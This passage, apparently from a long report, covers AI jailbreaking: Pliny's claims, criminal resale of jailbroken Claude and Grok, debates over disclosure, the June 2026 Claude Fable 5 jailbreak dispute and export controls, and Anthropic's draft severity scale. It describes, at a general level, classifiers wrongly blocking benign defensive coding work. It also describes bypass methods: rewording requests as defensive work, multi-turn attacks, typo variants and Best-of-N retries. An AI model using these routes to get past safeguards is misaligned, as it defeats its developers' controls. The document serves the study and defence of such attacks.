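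Pliny also leads BT6, a group of 28 people. According to Latent Space, they must pass a check of their skill and integrity to join. The group's own web page, *Frontier AI Red Team*, credits him with breaking every leading model within hours of release. This is plausible for some harmful requests, given the institute's results, but Pliny did not say in his gpt-oss post how many attempts he made or how reliably the jailbreak worked.

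Sharma and colleagues note that Pliny's "God-Mode" jailbreak, which works on models without classifiers, was not among the successful attacks in Anthropic's private bounty. This doesn't show how Pliny himself would have done, since he could have adapted the prompt.

Pliny did not compete for the prize money in the public challenge. On the podcast he complained of faults in the interface, errors by the automated judge and changes to the goal, and he wanted Anthropic to publish the data. Anthropic admitted problems with its grader, which had refused to assess about 1% of submissions, but by the company's count, rerunning the grader would have changed the result for only 0.26% of all submissions. He and John V say that they have also turned down work for companies, and that BT6 isn't interested in projects whose data it can't release.

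In July 2026, Pliny, who also claimed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, said he had found a universal jailbreak technique. Contrary to his usual practice, he decided to withhold it from the public so that he could disclose it to developers.

### Criminal resale

Other people sell access to jailbroken models, so their customers, like FlowGPT's visitors in 2023, don't need to know how to jailbreak one themselves. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a seller called Trim, who posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language forum in March 2026. By June he was marketing a tool that used jailbroken Claude models to look for weaknesses in websites. He said he had built it using Claude access bought from a reseller for $4. In August, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* described Kriminal,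 a chatbot for criminals that costs up to $99 a month. Its operators deny that it is a jailbroken version of another company's model, but researchers at the security firm ThreatDown found the name of xAI's Grok in its code, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when they asked. Claude's name is also in the code, but no other evidence confirms that Kriminal uses it. The operators advertise more than 2,300 active users, a figure nobody has verified.

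### Publishing jailbreaks or reporting them privately

Pliny and John V argue that a model's guardrails are "security theater". In their view, restrictions make models less capable for everyone without making the world safer, because open models are not far behind and anyone can modify them. They think the useful work is securing the whole system around a model and preventing harm in the physical world. They want jailbreak data to be public so that anyone can study it.

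They also say that hackers knew about gradual, multi-turn attacks years before academics wrote about them. The interviews by Inie and colleagues partly support this, since they predate the Crescendo paper by more than a year. Researchers could have tested defences against such attacks sooner if they had followed hobbyists' work more closely.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue for telling developers about a jailbreak before publishing it. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and publishing a powerful one before it is fixed gives criminals time to extract dangerous information. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

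But they agree with many of the jailbreakers' complaints about the existing programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any formal way to report jailbreaks. Both companies require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to report jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The developers grade the reports themselves, by criteria that the researchers can't see, and have a reason to play down the results. Many jailbreakers post on X rather than stay silent permanently.

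Researchers who report a jailbreak elsewhere may get no useful reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria and accept reports year-round. Eventually, they want an independent organisation to receive reports, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and pay rewards. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though developers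 don't have to act on them.

A disclosure deadline works well for ordinary software because a patch usually removes the flaw. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme on the grounds that fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, citing methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But in 2023, random typos revived a jailbreak that OpenAI had apparently blocked on GPT-3.5. If a fix covers only the reported wording, publishing even a general description after the deadline could help someone find a version that still works.

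The harm from publishing a jailbreak also depends on what it unlocks. According to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, which supports Pliny's view that attackers have other options. That argument is strong for a prompt that produces rude jokes or explicit lyrics, but much weaker for one that produces weapons or hacking advice that only the most capable closed models can give.

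## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic withdrew the model and restored it in July. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was, and attack success rates don't measure severity. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale that does.

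### The release and Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its safeguards.

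The classifiers were strict from the start. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described them as almost certainly stricter than those on any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

On 10 June, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 with a method that used several AI agents. He posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said was the model's system prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that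 guard against the worst harms.

The dispute was partly about the meaning of "jailbreak". Getting a model to answer after it has refused is a jailbreak in the usual sense. Anthropic used a narrower definition, which also requires meaningful help with something very dangerous. Pliny's screenshots don't meet that definition if Anthropic described them correctly, but only Anthropic could check its records to see which model had answered.

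### Amazon's report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, were also testing Fable 5. They gave it code that contained security flaws. The model refused a direct request to look for the flaws, but it identified several when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary defensive work. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy did so the same day, but also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

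Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. Anthropic knew about Amazon's finding by then, but according to Nolan's source it had no warning that the government considered the model a security threat.

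The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and received its last reply just before 10 p.m. Eastern time.

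### How serious the finding was

Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). They also objected to Anthropic's response. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that when the government raised the jailbreak with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he replied that it was not serious. Another official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a third official, who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

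In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and the jailbreak was narrow. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that demonstrated an exploit.

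These tests are good evidence that Fable 5's answers gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of what the technique could do on harder code, because Amazon's researchers had used publicly catalogued flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and weaker models could find the ones in the report. Testing whether the same rewording could unlock the underlying model's rarest abilities would require code whose flaws other models miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique abilities, but does not report such a test.

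Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review the Amazon paper, which she said she did without pay. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris says she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper. In her view, the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard. The model had fixed flaws and helped people write tests for the fixes, which is what defenders need from it every day. The researchers also had to do several steps by hand to produce the test scripts.

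The same work can help an attacker, because a model must find a flaw before fixing it. A test that confirms a fix may also have to trigger the original flaw, so it can resemble an exploit. Moussouris did not deny that the capability has two uses, but she argued that removing it would make the model worse at defence, while attackers could turn to other models, including foreign and open-weight ones that US export controls can't reach.

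Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories said that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Their support for Moussouris is weaker evidence than one would expect from their number, because she wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper.

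The government may have had another reason to act besides the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials were concerned about Chinese access to Mythos, although it was unclear who had gained access or how. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass, and why it singled out foreign nationals. A rule based on nationality would not stop an American from using a jailbreak. Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control expert at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), because it barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British staff from research.

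Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor after a dispute over a Pentagon contract. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether officials were acting on objective security concerns. One unnamed official complained that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". All this makes the order weak evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was, though it doesn't show that the officials' fears were insincere.

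### The new classifier and its false alarms

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says any information that gets through in the remaining cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

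The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop an attacker who kept revising the request to get past it. Earlier tests of other defences found large differences between the success rates of static and adaptive attacks.

Blocking the technique also does little to keep the information in Amazon's report from attackers, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the same flaws. The new classifier would matter more if the technique also worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

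Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It does not say how many more, although it gave a figure for its 2025 classifiers. Without a figure for the new one, users can't judge whether the added protection is worth the inconvenience.

Moussouris had predicted this drawback. She had also written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", which the 99% figure seems to contradict, but her main point was that a fix would weaken the model for defenders. In July, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the false alarms were having that effect. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so when Fable 5 flags their defensive work they have to use a weaker model. She also thought other US developers would now feel pressure to make their safeguards too sensitive.

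Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks many fewer harmless requests. That update did not concern the cybersecurity classifier.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits or breaking into a network, even though professional testers do this legitimately, because Fable 5 cannot reliably confirm who is asking. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of this but blocks much of it as a safety margin. Ordinary debugging and fixing known flaws count as benign, though the classifiers sometimes block them by mistake.

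The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on which of these requests it unlocks:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but only within the safety margin or slightly beyond it. The answer is therefore unlikely to do much harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic usually considers these low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do only one thing with them.
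- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with one technique.

Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, minor. It also said that nobody had found a universal one.

Requests about code are hard to sort into the categories. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other models can find it and high-risk if they can't, but a classifier can't predict from the request alone what Fable 5 will find. Two requests with the same wording but different code could deserve different treatment. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it would still have to estimate whether other models could have found the same flaw.

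Researchers also disagree about how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Anthropic's 2025 bounty required success on all ten forbidden questions, whereas Timm and colleagues required it on 75% of the requests in one domain. Poireault reports that Anthropic and its partners are working on a standard definition.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates findings on five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high severity to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

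An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
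| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise the assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. The assessor might raise it, for example, if a narrow or unreliable technique revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

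*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack. Its breadth is high because it works on many tasks, and its discoverability is at the maximum because anyone can find it. If people can paste it in and get an answer, it is also easy to weaponise. If the model then gives help that speeds up even experts, beyond what any other tool offers, the capability gain is high too, and the total puts the jailbreak at CJS-4, the level Anthropic gives it.

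If the finder had spent months on the same prompt and told only Anthropic about it, discoverability would fall to zero, lowering the total, though the prompt would work just as often. If every free model could already give the same help, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would drop to CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the effect of timing with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

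By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would also score at or near zero for capability gain, even though it was easy to use and the press soon described it. The government believed the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities, so it would presumably have given a higher score. The scale would have made clear that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, but they would still have needed tests on harder code to find out who was right.

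### What the scale measures that a success rate does not

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works, but a useless answer and a dangerous one count equally if the judge accepts both. A jailbreak that always produces a textbook example of a database attack has a success rate of 100% and a severity of CJS-0. One that works once in a hundred attempts could be far more serious if the answer reveals an unknown flaw in banking software. Success rates affect a jailbreak's rating on the scale only indirectly, because an unreliable technique takes more effort to use and someone may have to sort the good outputs from the bad.

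The scale also accounts for human skill, which success rates don't measure. Anthropic separates cybersecurity knowledge from skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if the attacker must be a security expert to use the output, and lower for ease of weaponisation if the attacker must be good at prompting. The work of finding the technique counts separately, under discoverability. Red teamers needed many hours to find each complete jailbreak of Anthropic's older classifiers, but someone who obtained a finished prompt might need only minutes to use it.

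Automated attacks fit this scheme less well. The scale gives a jailbreak a lower score for ease of weaponisation if it needs many retries, but it also defines ease of weaponisation by human effort. Best-of-N Jailbreaking may need thousands of attempts, which a program makes unattended, so it is hard to weaponise by the first criterion but easy by the second. The final version of the scale should probably count an attacker's working time and computing costs separately.

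### Weaknesses of the draft and its status

The scale measures a jailbreak's capability gain against other tools, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though attackers as a group have gained. This method is reasonable for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since blocking one source of help achieves little if another is freely available. It is less suitable for a government that wants to know whether AI models in general are becoming more dangerous.

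Discoverability is also hard to judge. A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately can't know whether a criminal has already found it, and a low score could lead a developer to respond too slowly. Developers benefit from low scores for their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had complained that companies graded reports by secret criteria. A published scale removes some of the secrecy, but the company may still do the grading.

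The four axes also leave out transferability. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring system of a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, treats it as a major factor. Its score runs from 0 to 10 and is calculated as

10 × (0.25BV + 0.15BM + 0.3RT + 0.3FD).

BV and BM measure how many vendors and models the jailbreak affects, RT measures how easily it adapts to other subjects, and FD measures the quality of the harmful output. A technique that works on every vendor's models therefore gets four points for that alone. This scoring suits a programme that needs to warn many companies, while Anthropic's scale suits one judging the danger from a particular model. The formula has no term for the attacker's skill or for what other tools can already do.

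In 2025, Willison criticised Anthropic for concentrating on universal jailbreaks, because a narrow one could still be worrying. The draft partly addresses this by letting an assessor raise the level of a narrow jailbreak that produces something severe. Moussouris's criticism is more fundamental, although she aimed it at the safeguards rather than the scale. She argues that the danger comes from flaws in software, which remain whether or not a model is allowed to find them. A severity scale measures how much a jailbreak helps attackers, without accounting for what defenders lose when a developer blocks it.

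Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks. It promises to start deploying temporary defences against the most severe ones as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It also opened a programme on HackerOne where security researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft and asked for comments.
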